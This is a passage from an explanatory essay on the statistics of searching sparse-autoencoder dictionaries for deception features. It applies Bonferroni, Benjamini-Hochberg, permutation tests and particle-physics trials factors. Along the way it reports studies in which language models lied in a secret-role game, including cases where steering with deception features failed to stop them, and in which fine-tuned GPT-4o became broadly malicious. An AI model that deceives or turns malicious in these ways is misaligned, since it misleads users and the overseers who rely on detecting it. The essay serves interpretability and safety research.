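# False discoveries when searching millions of sparse-autoencoder features for deception and danger

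## How features are searched for, and three ways a find can be false

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few parts, called features, drawn from a stock of thousands or millions. Many features have a recognisable theme, such as a famous bridge or an error in computer code. Since 2024, several groups have reported features for lying, manipulation, power-seeking and other conduct that would be dangerous in an AI system. A real feature of that kind would be valuable because it might show that a model is deceiving its user when the text looks innocent. But anyone who searches millions of features for one that resembles deception is likely to find one, even if the model has no real deception feature. Particle physicists and astronomers, who look for faint signals in very large amounts of data, have long had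 methods for dealing with this problem, but interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has only begun to adopt them.

### From an activation vector to a few features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than the vector has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

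The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector **x** and computes one number for each feature *i*:

fᵢ(**x**) = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ)

The weights **w**ᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training. The result is the feature's activation on that token, and where it is zero the feature is inactive. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant **c**:

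**x̂** = **c** + Σ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Training minimises the squared error between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty on the total activation of the features. The penalty drives most feature activations to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this design on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. For OpenAI's GPT-4, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) replaced the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The reconstruction is never exact. For Claude 3 Sonnet it accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so the features may have missed up to 35%.

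In the largest Claude dictionary, the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" was one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next most active were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, for phrases containing "Golden Gate", for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. An SAE produces only numbers, so a person or a language model has to write these descriptions, called labels, by reading the texts on which a feature is most active and identifying what they have in common. With millions of features, another language model nearly always writes the labels.

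One predictable error is to give a feature too broad a label. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label describing it as active on every "stop" still earned a high score from an automatic grader, because the grader mostly checked whether the label covered the feature's activations and hardly checked whether it also covered text where the feature was inactive. Labels also describe a feature's strongest activations best. When Templeton and colleagues graded texts across the whole range of activation for four features, the texts matched the labels less well as activation fell.

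### Why dictionaries have grown

An SAE's dictionary is its full set of features. The company Goodfire released widely used dictionaries of 65,536 features for Llama models, including one from an SAE that McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire reports that 121 features are active at once in the 70B version. Dictionaries for the largest commercial models are far bigger, in order to cover rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even with 34 million features. They estimate that a dictionary must have around a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

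Many features in a large dictionary never activate, so they don't count as working. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over ten million tokens, and Gao and colleagues used the same criterion.

| SAE | Features | Dead | Live (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small (Templeton and colleagues) | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium (Templeton and colleagues) | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
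| Claude 3 Sonnet, large (Templeton and colleagues) | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no countermeasures in training. Their dictionary for GPT-4 is half the size of the largest one for Claude but has more live features. The risk of false finds depends on the live count, since a feature that never activates cannot be mistaken for anything. The live count also depends on the data. A feature that activates once in a million tokens counts as live in the table but will probably not activate in a test on a few hundred short texts.

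Larger dictionaries also split a theme into several features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Ten features with "deception" in their labels may therefore be fragments of one theme, so counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

### Four kinds of search

Nobody can read 12 million features. Researchers use four kinds of search instead, often one after another.

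The simplest search method is to give the model a chosen prompt and read the labels of the most active features. Templeton and colleagues describe targeted prompts as their primary strategy, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs, lets users do this with Llama 3.3 70B. The search is fast, but it leaves the researcher a lot of choice. With 121 features active per token, a 50-token prompt yields about 6,000 activations, any of which might come from a feature with a suggestive label. The most active features often concern punctuation or particular words. Templeton and colleagues therefore often kept only features active on every prompt in a set, and excluded those also active on a set of contrasting prompts.

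Comparing two larger sets of texts turns that filter into a ranking. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the usual method. For each text, they took a feature's highest activation on any token. They then divided the difference between the two sets' averages by the pooled standard deviation (Cohen's *d*) and kept the 100 features with the highest values. A variant compares two versions of a model on the same prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly malicious after further training on bad advice in a narrow domain. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had risen and took the top 1,000 as candidates.

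Keyword search looks for words in feature labels, without using the model's activity. Visitors to the page for Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* can search labels this way. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) collected features for its experiments on lying by searching labels for deception. Overly broad labels bring in features that have little to do with the concept, and the search misses features that do track it if their labels use other words.

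Finally, researchers can choose features by their effect on the model's output. They test this by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with each of their 1,000 candidates. For the promising ones, they adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and they kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a different combination of methods, in which researchers keep the features with the 200 largest increases in each subject area and then select from them by hand using their labels.

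These searches do not return the same features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features of two of Google's Gemma 2 models on how well their directions match the words that activate them and on how strongly they promote those words in the output. Few features scored high on both. Features tied to the input were common in the early layers, and features tied to the output were common in the late ones. When the researchers discarded features with weak effects on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the top statistical scores are not the best ones for steering. Papers may use "deception feature" for both a feature found by ranking and one found by a steering search, although the evidence for each is quite different.

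### What counts as a false discovery

The null hypothesis here is that a feature has no relation to the concept being searched for. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If they reject a null hypothesis that is true, the find is a false discovery.

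A researcher who tests 1,000 features unrelated to deception at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about 50 to pass, because each has a 5% chance. If the tests are independent, the number will be between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time. If the researcher also tests ten features that really are related to deception, and all ten pass, about 50 of the roughly 60 finds will be false, and the p-values can't be used to identify them with certainty. At the same threshold, about 600,000 of 12 million live but unrelated features would pass.

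Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the example of a dictionary of 32,000 features, where a researcher interested in sentiment might find hundreds that seem to correlate with it. He complains that researchers often pick features that look interpretable, set arbitrary thresholds, or report correlations without allowing for the number of comparisons. Reading labels on a chosen prompt involves no p-value, but it is no safer, because the researcher still selects the most striking of many candidates without estimating how striking the best one would be by chance.

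### Chance, confounds, and talk about deception

A reported deception feature can be a false discovery in three ways. Its association with deception may be a coincidence in the texts examined. The association may be real but come from a confound, meaning something else that differs between the texts, such as topic or style. Or the feature may track deception as a subject of conversation but play no part when the model itself deceives.

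Features that are rarely active can easily seem related to deception by chance. Suppose a researcher has 20 honest and 20 deceptive texts, and an unrelated feature is active on five of the 40. The probability that all five are deceptive is about 2.4%. In a dictionary with 10,000 such features, about 236 would be active only on deceptive texts and could be mistaken for deception detectors. Testing them on new texts would rule out most of them.

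New texts do not help rule out a confound if the researcher collects them in the same way as the originals. Ma and colleagues showed how common this problem can be in a study of reasoning features. Text in which a model works through a problem step by step differs from a direct answer both in its reasoning and in its use of words such as "wait" and "but". The researchers took a few of the words that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserted them into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active. For each remaining candidate, a language model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature was no longer active. No feature met the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning itself.

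Ma and colleagues set a strict standard, and a feature that fails it may still be useful. But their analysis gives a reason to expect the same problem with other abstract concepts. In a simplified mathematical model, reasoning appears in the activations as one fixed cue plus a component that varies over many dimensions, because the same argument can take many forms. The sparsity penalty keeps the cue and suppresses the varied component, and the suppression grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Deception can also take many forms and may come with much simpler cues.

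Something similar may have happened in the insider-trading part of DeLeeuw and colleagues' study. They compared SAE activations for cases where a model made an illegal trade with cases where it refused. The features that best separated the two groups included ones for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The researchers took this as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. A simpler reading is that the cases ending in a trade had more to do with orders and quantities, which would be enough to rank these features highest.

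The remaining kind of error can occur even when the label is right. A model trained on a large share of the world's writing has processed many stories about liars and must have some way to represent them. Templeton and colleagues, who reported features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested this difference with a game in which a model holds a secret role and does better by denying it. All 38 models they tried lied at least once. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers steered with more than 100 features related to deception and could not stop the model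 from lying, although steering with a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The study is preliminary, with between two and 30 trials per model in the game, but a feature's inactivity during a plain lie is hard to reconcile with a label of "deception".

One of those ineffective features was labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered the same model with a feature that had the same label, and this had a large effect on whether the model claimed to be conscious. So a feature can influence what a model writes without being what makes it lie.

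Being active during a lie and helping to cause it are also separate properties. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used simple linear classifiers, not SAEs, to compare lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the situation rewarded them. The directions for the two kinds of lie overlapped only partly, with a cosine of about 0.5 for invented facts, where 1 would mean identical and chance would give 0.011. A feature found with instructed lies may therefore miss part of what happens in unprompted ones. At the last token before the model's answer, a classifier distinguished upcoming unprompted lies from honest replies with only 53% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Detection worked better elsewhere, but directions taken from this token worked best for steering.

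Correcting for the number of tests protects only against chance findings. It lowers the p-value required, but a confounded feature can still meet that threshold, because its association is real and its p-value shrinks as data is added. Suppose a feature for financial vocabulary differs between honest and deceptive texts by half a standard deviation. With 50 texts of each kind, the p-value is about 0.014. With 500 of each, it is below one in a trillion, small enough to pass even a very strict correction for 34 million features. A feature for talk about deception passes just as easily if only the deceptive texts mention lies. To expose it, researchers need transcripts in which the model deceives and nobody mentions deception.

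## Correcting for the number of features searched

A reported feature can be false for several reasons, but chance is the only one that researchers can control with arithmetic. The calculation depends on how many features they tested and which mistake would do the most harm. Statisticians have several standard corrections, and particle physicists have their own for signals that could appear anywhere in a range. All of these work for SAE features too, except a shortcut that physicists use to avoid long simulations.

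### Keeping out every false find

Suppose a researcher tests *N* features and reports those with a p-value below some limit *t*. An unrelated feature has a probability *t* of passing, so the probability that at least one passes cannot exceed *N* times *t*. Setting *t* = α/*N* therefore keeps the risk of any false find at or below α, which is usually 5%. This is the Bonferroni correction. An equivalent form leaves the limit alone and adjusts the smallest p-value found:

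p_global ≤ N × p_min

Statisticians call the probability of at least one false find the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction controls it however the tests depend on one another. For independent tests, the Šidák correction gives the exact value:

p_global = 1 − (1 − p_min)^N

The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections hardly differ when p-values are small. With 34 million features and α = 5%, the p-value threshold for each feature is 1.47 × 10⁻⁹ with Bonferroni and 1.51 × 10⁻⁹ with Šidák. SAE features are not independent, so Bonferroni is the safer choice. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) give physicists the same advice for searches whose tests overlap, in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*.

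### Accepting a known share of false finds

A limit strict enough to keep out every false find also keeps out many real ones. A researcher who only wants a list of leads may be content if 5% of the list is false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this share, the false discovery rate. The researcher sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / N) × α

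and reports the first *k* features. The reasoning is simple. At a limit *t*, about *N* × *t* unrelated features pass by chance. If *k* features pass in all, the false share is about *N* × *t*/*k*, and this equals α when *t* = *k*α/*N*. For 100 reported features out of 34 million, the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and about five of the 100 will be chance finds.

Grosso and colleagues simulated a search of 50 groups of particle collisions, ten of which contained a planted signal. Without correction, 85% of runs flagged at least one group that had no signal. The Bonferroni correction lowered that to 4%, but it detected only 3.4 of the ten signals on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure detected 4.9. On average, about 4% of its detections were false, although 22% of runs had at least one false detection.

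The guarantee covers the whole list, and confounds can make it nearly useless for the few features a researcher cares about. Suppose 10,000 features differ between honest and deceptive texts only because the topics differ. These associations are real, so they count as correct finds. The limit for 10,000 reported features is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times looser than for 100, and it allows about 500 chance finds. If the researcher then picks out five features whose labels mention deception, all five may be among those 500.

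Benjamini-Hochberg also needs the tests to be independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a low p-value for one feature makes low p-values for others more likely. Neighbouring genes usually meet this condition, but SAE features may not. In dictionaries that keep only the largest activations on each token, one feature can push another out. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version allows for any kind of dependence by dividing the limit by

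c(N) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

For 34 million features, c(N) is about 17.9, and the limit for 100 reported features falls to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. For a list of 17 features or fewer, this version is stricter than Bonferroni, so there is no reason to use it. Another method controls the false discovery rate without p-values by comparing the features with artificial copies called knockoffs.

### Shuffling the labels

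Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg both start from p-values for single features, and these have to be accurate even when they are tiny. Such accuracy is hard to get for SAE features because they are zero most of the time. For the earlier example of a feature active on five of 40 texts, all of them deceptive, the exact probability was 2.4%. A standard t-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped data, gives about 0.8% if the five activations are equal. Such a test should not be trusted to give accurate p-values near one in a billion. Lyons (2014) reports in *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* that statisticians ridicule physicists for relying on the extreme tails of distributions, for much the same reason.

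A permutation test does without the assumption. If no feature has any relation to deception, the labels "honest" and "deceptive" are interchangeable, so a researcher can shuffle them and see what turns up. Keeping the largest result from each shuffle corrects for the size of the search at the same time:

1. Compute a statistic Tᵢ for every feature, such as Cohen's *d* between the deceptive and the honest texts.
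2. Shuffle the labels among the texts, recompute all *N* statistics and record the largest, M.
3. Repeat this *B* times, for example 999.
4. For each feature, compute p_global = (1 + the number of shuffles with M ≥ Tᵢ) / (B + 1).

A feature with a global p-value below 0.05 scored higher than the best of all *N* features in at least 95% of the shuffles. Shuffling keeps each text's activations together, so features that respond alike continue to do so. The correction is therefore milder when many features respond alike, unlike Bonferroni's.

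The test also takes little compute. With 999 shuffles, the global p-value can go as low as 0.001. Measuring a single feature's p-value down to the Bonferroni limit would take nearly 700 million shuffles. In physics, Grosso and colleagues explain, calibrating a search that uses machine learning can require retraining the model for every simulated dataset. An SAE search avoids this because the SAE was already trained on other text and the researcher can reuse the stored activations.

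Researchers should shuffle whole texts rather than individual tokens. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so shuffling them individually treats one long text as thousands of independent observations and produces p-values that are far too small. Texts written from the same template also resemble each other, so researchers should shuffle them as a group.

### Local and global significance in physics

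Particle physicists meet the same problem when they look for an unknown particle. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, a new particle would appear as a bump in an otherwise smooth histogram of masses, but nobody knows at which mass. The local p-value is the probability that background alone would produce such a bump at the place where it appeared. The global p-value is the probability of one at least as strong anywhere in the range. Physicists call the loss of significance from local to global the look-elsewhere effect, and they measure it by the trials factor:

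trials factor = p_global / p_local

The CMS experiment at the LHC gives the public a rule of thumb for estimating how many places a bump could have appeared, which is to divide the width of the mass range by the width of the bump. The result can easily be 10 or 100. If it is 100, a fluctuation with a local probability of one in ten thousand is unexciting, because the chance of one that large somewhere in the range is about one in a hundred.

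Physicists usually quote p-values in sigma, the number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. In a one-sided test, three sigma means a p-value of 0.00135 and five sigma means 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. By convention, a discovery needs five sigma. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces this rule to a rough allowance for the number of trials. Grosso and colleagues recount that in 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance would produce several four-sigma bumps every year, but a five-sigma bump only about every 35 years. He advised theorists to wait for nearly five sigma.

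By that measure, searching 34 million features once is equivalent to 340 years of searching in Rosenfeld's field. It should produce about ten five-sigma results by chance.

Judging by eye did not protect physicists from false discoveries. A colleague of the physicist Luis Alvarez wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no signal. The first person to use it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. Interpretability researchers could run a similar test by searching data known not to contain the concept.

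The five-sigma rule traditionally applies to the local value. For the Higgs boson, ATLAS, the other large experiment at the LHC, reported 5.9 sigma locally and 5.1 globally, which corresponds to a trials factor of about 100. Grosso and colleagues propose applying the rule to the global value instead for any particle that established theory does not predict.

### A bump that faded

At the end of 2015, both ATLAS and CMS saw more pairs of photons than expected with a combined mass near 750 GeV. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), the ATLAS paper, gives a local significance of 3.9 sigma for one type of particle and 3.8 for another, and a global significance of 2.1 sigma for both. The p-value is about one in 21,000 at 3.9 sigma and one in 56 at 2.1 sigma, so the trials factor for the first type was around 370.

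According to *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016), ATLAS obtained the global value by simulating experiments that contained only background and finding the mass and width with the largest excess in each one. The permutation test on the largest statistic uses the same idea. CMS found an excess of 3.4 sigma locally and 1.6 sigma globally at about the same mass, though for a much narrower particle. In 2016 ATLAS collected nearly four times as much data, and *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports no significant excess at that mass.

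Two experiments found the same striking bump, but it was a statistical fluctuation. The global values had already been good reason for caution. In a dictionary of 34 million live features, about 1,600 unrelated ones would reach 3.9 sigma by chance.

The loss of significance can be greater still. *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (Chekanov and Weik, 2026) cites a 2020 ATLAS search whose largest bump had a local significance of 2.8 sigma but a global p-value of 0.3, or 0.5 sigma. Part of that drop reflects uncertainty about the shape of the background. Chekanov and Weik also simulated searches through several histograms at once. A local significance of 5 sigma in any one of 28 histograms corresponded to only 2.5 to 2.8 sigma globally, and in any one of 280 to only about 1.5 sigma. These figures assume that the histograms are independent, so they somewhat understate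 the global significance.

### Why the physicists' shortcut does not carry over

Estimating very small p-values by simulation takes many runs. A global p-value at five sigma requires around ten million simulated experiments. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trials factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, used earlier results by the statistician R. B. Davies to reduce that number to about a hundred.

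Let q(m) be the test statistic at mass *m*, which in the usual case is the square of the local significance. As *m* moves across the range, q(m) traces a wavy curve. An upcrossing is a point where the curve rises through a chosen level. If the curve exceeds a level *c* anywhere, it must either start above *c* or cross it on the way up. For high levels this gives

p_global ≈ p_local + ⟨N(c)⟩

where ⟨N(c)⟩ is the expected number of upcrossings of *c* in background alone. Upcrossings of a high level are too rare to count, but Davies had worked out how quickly their number falls as the level rises. Physicists can therefore count them at a low level c₀ and extrapolate:

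⟨N(c)⟩ = ⟨N(c₀)⟩ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

In Gross and Vitells's example, 100 simulated experiments averaged 4.34 upcrossings of the level 0.5. A five-sigma bump corresponds to *c* = 25, for which the formula gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ expected upcrossings. The local p-value is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is two-sided because the example counts deficits as well as excesses. The trials factor is therefore about 37, compared with about 24 at three sigma. It grows with the significance of the bump, which the rule of thumb about widths does not account for.

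The shortcut depends on *m* being continuous. Tests at neighbouring masses use almost the same data, so the curve is smooth, and the number of upcrossings reflects how many separate chances for a fluctuation the range contains. *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (Ananiev and Read, 2023) found that the count misses upcrossings once the spacing between tested masses exceeds about a third of the distance over which the curve stays correlated. With even wider spacing, the tests become effectively independent and the extrapolation no longer describes them. In an example by Grosso and colleagues, the extrapolation overstated the trials factor about twofold under these conditions.

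The features in a dictionary have no natural order along a coordinate like mass, so renumbering them would change the number of upcrossings without changing the data. If the features were independent, extrapolating from a level of 0.5 to five sigma would overstate the number of trials about threefold in a one-sided search. Sorting features by the similarity of their directions would not produce a smooth curve, because the directions spread out over thousands of dimensions. Researchers can still use the permutation test on a dictionary because it does not depend on the order of the features.

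### The numbers for real dictionaries

The table applies the corrections to three counts of live features. The smallest is the full size of Goodfire's dictionaries for Llama. The middle count is roughly the number of live features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest is the number if none of that dictionary's features were dead. All limits are for α = 5%, with one-sided sigma values in brackets.

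| | 65,536 features | 12 million | 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance finds at p < 0.001 | 66 | 12,000 | 34,000 |
| Expected chance finds at five sigma | 0.02 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Bonferroni limit | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ (4.8) | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ (5.8) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ (5.9) |
| Benjamini-Hochberg limit, 100 features reported | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ (3.8) | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ (4.9) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ (5.1) |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli limit, 100 features reported | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ (4.4) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ (5.5) | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ (5.6) |
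| Fewest texts per group to reach the Bonferroni limit | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Fewest matched pairs to reach the Bonferroni limit | 21 | 28 | 30 |

The five-sigma rule is strict enough for a dictionary of 65,536 features, where the chance of any false discovery is about 2%, but the largest dictionaries need nearly six sigma. A threshold of p < 0.001, which would be acceptable in most sciences, is far too lax for either.

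The last two rows follow from how an exact permutation test works. The researcher goes through every possible division of the texts into two equal groups. With *n* texts in each group, there are (2n)!/(n!)² divisions, and the smallest possible one-sided p-value is one divided by that number. A feature reaches it only if its activation is higher on every deceptive text than on any honest one. With 16 texts per group, there are about 601 million divisions, so the smallest p-value is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, just above the limit for 34 million features. With 17 it is 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even a perfect deception feature can pass only if there are at least 17 texts per group. If each deceptive text has an honest counterpart, the researcher instead swaps labels within pairs. With *n* pairs there are 2ⁿ arrangements, so at least 30 pairs are needed.

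Features that are active only occasionally need more texts. With 20 texts per group, a feature that is silent on every honest text must be active on at least 19 of the deceptive ones to pass. With 100 per group, the minimum is 27. A real feature for a rare form of deception could easily fall short.

The permutation test on the largest statistic is not subject to quite the same minimum, because its p-value is already global. Five texts per group can be divided in 252 ways, which allows a global p-value as low as 0.004. But up to 135,000 unrelated features would separate the two groups perfectly by chance, so a real feature would stand out only if its gap between the groups were larger than theirs.

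Perfect separation is rare, so a realistic experiment has to be larger. Suppose a feature's average activation differs by half a standard deviation between deceptive and honest texts. A researcher needs about 50 texts of each kind for the feature to have an 80% chance of passing a single test at 5%. To have the same chance of passing the Bonferroni limit, the researcher needs about 255 of each kind when searching 65,536 features and about 370 when searching 34 million. A language model can write several hundred texts in minutes, so most studies can collect enough unless a person has to check by hand whether each text is deceptive.

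### How many trials were there?

The number of features in a dictionary is easy to look up, but it is rarely the right number of trials. Features that overlap count for less. Choudalakis, in *On hypothesis testing, trials factor, hypertests and the BumpHunter*, defines an effective number of trials Ñ as the number of independent tests that would carry the same risk of a false find:

1 − (1 − α)^Ñ = P(at least one p-value ≤ α)

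Ñ is 1 if all *N* tests always agree and *N* if they are independent. When a large dictionary splits one theme into eleven features, those features tend to pass or fail together, so they count as fewer than eleven independent trials. Correlations may have a similar effect in physics. Chekanov and Weik note that no LHC search has published a local excess of 4.5 sigma or more, although chance alone should have produced some by now. They suggest correlations between histograms as one possible reason.

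A researcher can leave out dead features, features that are silent on the texts under test, and features active on too few texts for their p-values to reach the Bonferroni limit, as long as the choice does not depend on which texts are deceptive. If 200,000 of 34 million features remain, the limit rises to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about five sigma.

The exact number of independent features has little effect on the required significance, because the tail of a normal distribution falls steeply. If 34 million features amounted to only one million independent ones, the threshold would drop from 5.9 to 5.3 sigma.

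Counting only the features leaves out other trials. Choudalakis counts every different test a researcher would consider as a trial, and suggests that "look in different ways effect" might be a better name for the look-elsewhere effect. In an SAE study, the researcher can choose the layer, the dictionary and the set of prompts, and can pool a feature's activations over a text by taking the maximum, the average or the value at the last token. Four layers, five sets of prompts and three ways of pooling make 60 combinations. With 34 million features in each, there are about two billion trials, and the limit falls to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or 6.6 sigma.

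Even so, the smallest usable experiment grows only from 17 to 20 texts per group, so trying many combinations does little harm if the researcher declares them all. The harm comes when a paper presents only the best combination and readers can't tell how many others the researcher tried. Grosso and colleagues advise physicists who apply several machine-learning methods to one dataset to run all of them on the same simulated backgrounds and report a single global p-value. For SAEs, this means applying each shuffle of the labels to all 60 combinations, converting the resulting statistics to a common scale, and keeping the largest.

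If a researcher keeps adding texts until a feature passes, each new check is another uncounted trial. The researcher can avoid this problem by fixing the number of texts in advance or by using e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often one checks the data.

There is no natural limit on which searches to count. Lyons observes that a graduate student may take "elsewhere" to mean the rest of one histogram, while the director general of CERN, which runs the LHC, may worry about false discoveries in any of its experiments. A company that searches ten dictionaries for deception, power-seeking and sabotage is closer to the director's position. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) therefore advises against working hard on an exact correction, and recommends reporting the local p-value with an approximate correction. This is sensible as long as researchers also state where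 else they looked, which Lyons asks for, as do Grosso and colleagues.

### Is such a strict correction necessary?

Many interpretability researchers would say that they are exploring and that a false lead wastes only an afternoon, which is right for the first stage of a search. Grosso and colleagues similarly separate screening from discovery, and suggest that physicists follow up any anomaly with a global significance above three sigma. But they also want a second stage with fresh data, a specific hypothesis and the full standard of proof.

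The second stage is much easier to pass, because only the features on the shortlist count as trials. For 1,000 candidates, the number that Wang and colleagues took forward from their ranking of GPT-4o's features, the Bonferroni limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and nine texts per group are enough to reach it. For ten candidates, five texts per group are enough. However, a researcher cannot choose the features and confirm them on the same texts. If a paper reports only one set of texts, every feature in the dictionary counts as a trial, even if the authors describe the work as exploratory.

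A more awkward problem is that the null hypothesis is almost never exactly true. Deceptive texts differ from honest ones in many small ways, so with enough data nearly every live feature will show some association with deception. With 10,000 texts of each kind, a feature whose average differs by a tenth of a standard deviation reaches seven sigma. It passes every correction in the table but is almost useless for telling the two kinds of text apart.

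Lyons (2013) gives an example in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* of how a fixed significance threshold misleads as data accumulates. One theory predicts one event and a rival predicts ten. If physicists observe ten, the result is 5.2 sigma from the first theory's prediction and exactly matches the rival's. They then run the experiment ten times as long, which raises the predictions to 10 and 100, and they observe 31 events. This result is 5.3 sigma from the first theory's prediction, but it is so far below 100 that the data now favour the first theory by a factor of about 100 million.

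The remedy is to test whether the association is large enough to matter. Instead of *d* = 0, the researcher takes as the null hypothesis that *d* is at most some minimum, such as 0.5, and computes

z = (d_observed − d_min) / standard error

To show that a feature's true *d* is above 0.5, a researcher with 10,000 texts of each kind would need an observed *d* of nearly 0.6 after correcting for 34 million features. Plain shuffling cannot test this, because it assumes that the two kinds of text do not differ at all. The researcher instead needs a confidence interval for each feature, widened to allow for the number of features. The 0.5 minimum is arbitrary, but to set one, the researcher has to say how strong a deception feature must be to matter. The minimum also removes weakly confounded features, though strongly confounded ones still pass.

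Finally, a Bayesian would object that p-values ignore how plausible a find was to begin with. By Bayes' theorem,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

where the likelihood ratio compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data. Lyons uses this to argue against a single threshold for all of physics. To provoke discussion, he suggests three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, five for the Higgs boson, seven for a whole new family of particles and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. Claims about SAE features differ in a similar way. A language model almost certainly represents deception as a topic, so modest evidence should be enough to identify a feature for it. The claim that a feature is active whenever the model itself lies is less plausible in advance and needs more support.

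The size of the search still matters in a Bayesian analysis because it affects the prior odds. If ten of 34 million features track deception, the prior odds for any one of them are about one to 3.4 million. To be 95% sure of a particular feature, the researcher needs data that are about 65 million times as likely if the feature tracks deception as if it does not. Grosso and colleagues write that Bayesians account for the search at the start of the analysis, while frequentists do so at the end.

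The advantage of the Bayesian approach is that features can start with different odds. Suppose a feature already has a deception label, which someone wrote after reading a separate set of texts, and that one in ten such labels is right. A likelihood ratio of 171 would then be enough to reach the same 95%, and a small experiment can provide that. The required ratio depends on how often such labels are right.

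## Safety features found and named by reading examples

Most reported safety features began with a researcher reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly and naming it after what those texts have in common. It is hard to judge how often these names are right, because the best-known studies describe individual features and don't count successes and failures.

### How Anthropic found its safety features

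Templeton and colleagues trained all three dictionaries on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Eight members of the team then looked for features relevant to safety, usually with a handful of prompts at a time. They had Claude write some of the prompts, for example by asking for cases of AIs pretending to be good. To find a feature for insecure code, they instead trained a classifier on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. They also ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's next word. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature ranked highest for making Claude continue with "cannot" was active on harmful content in general, including texts about drugs, violence and abuse.

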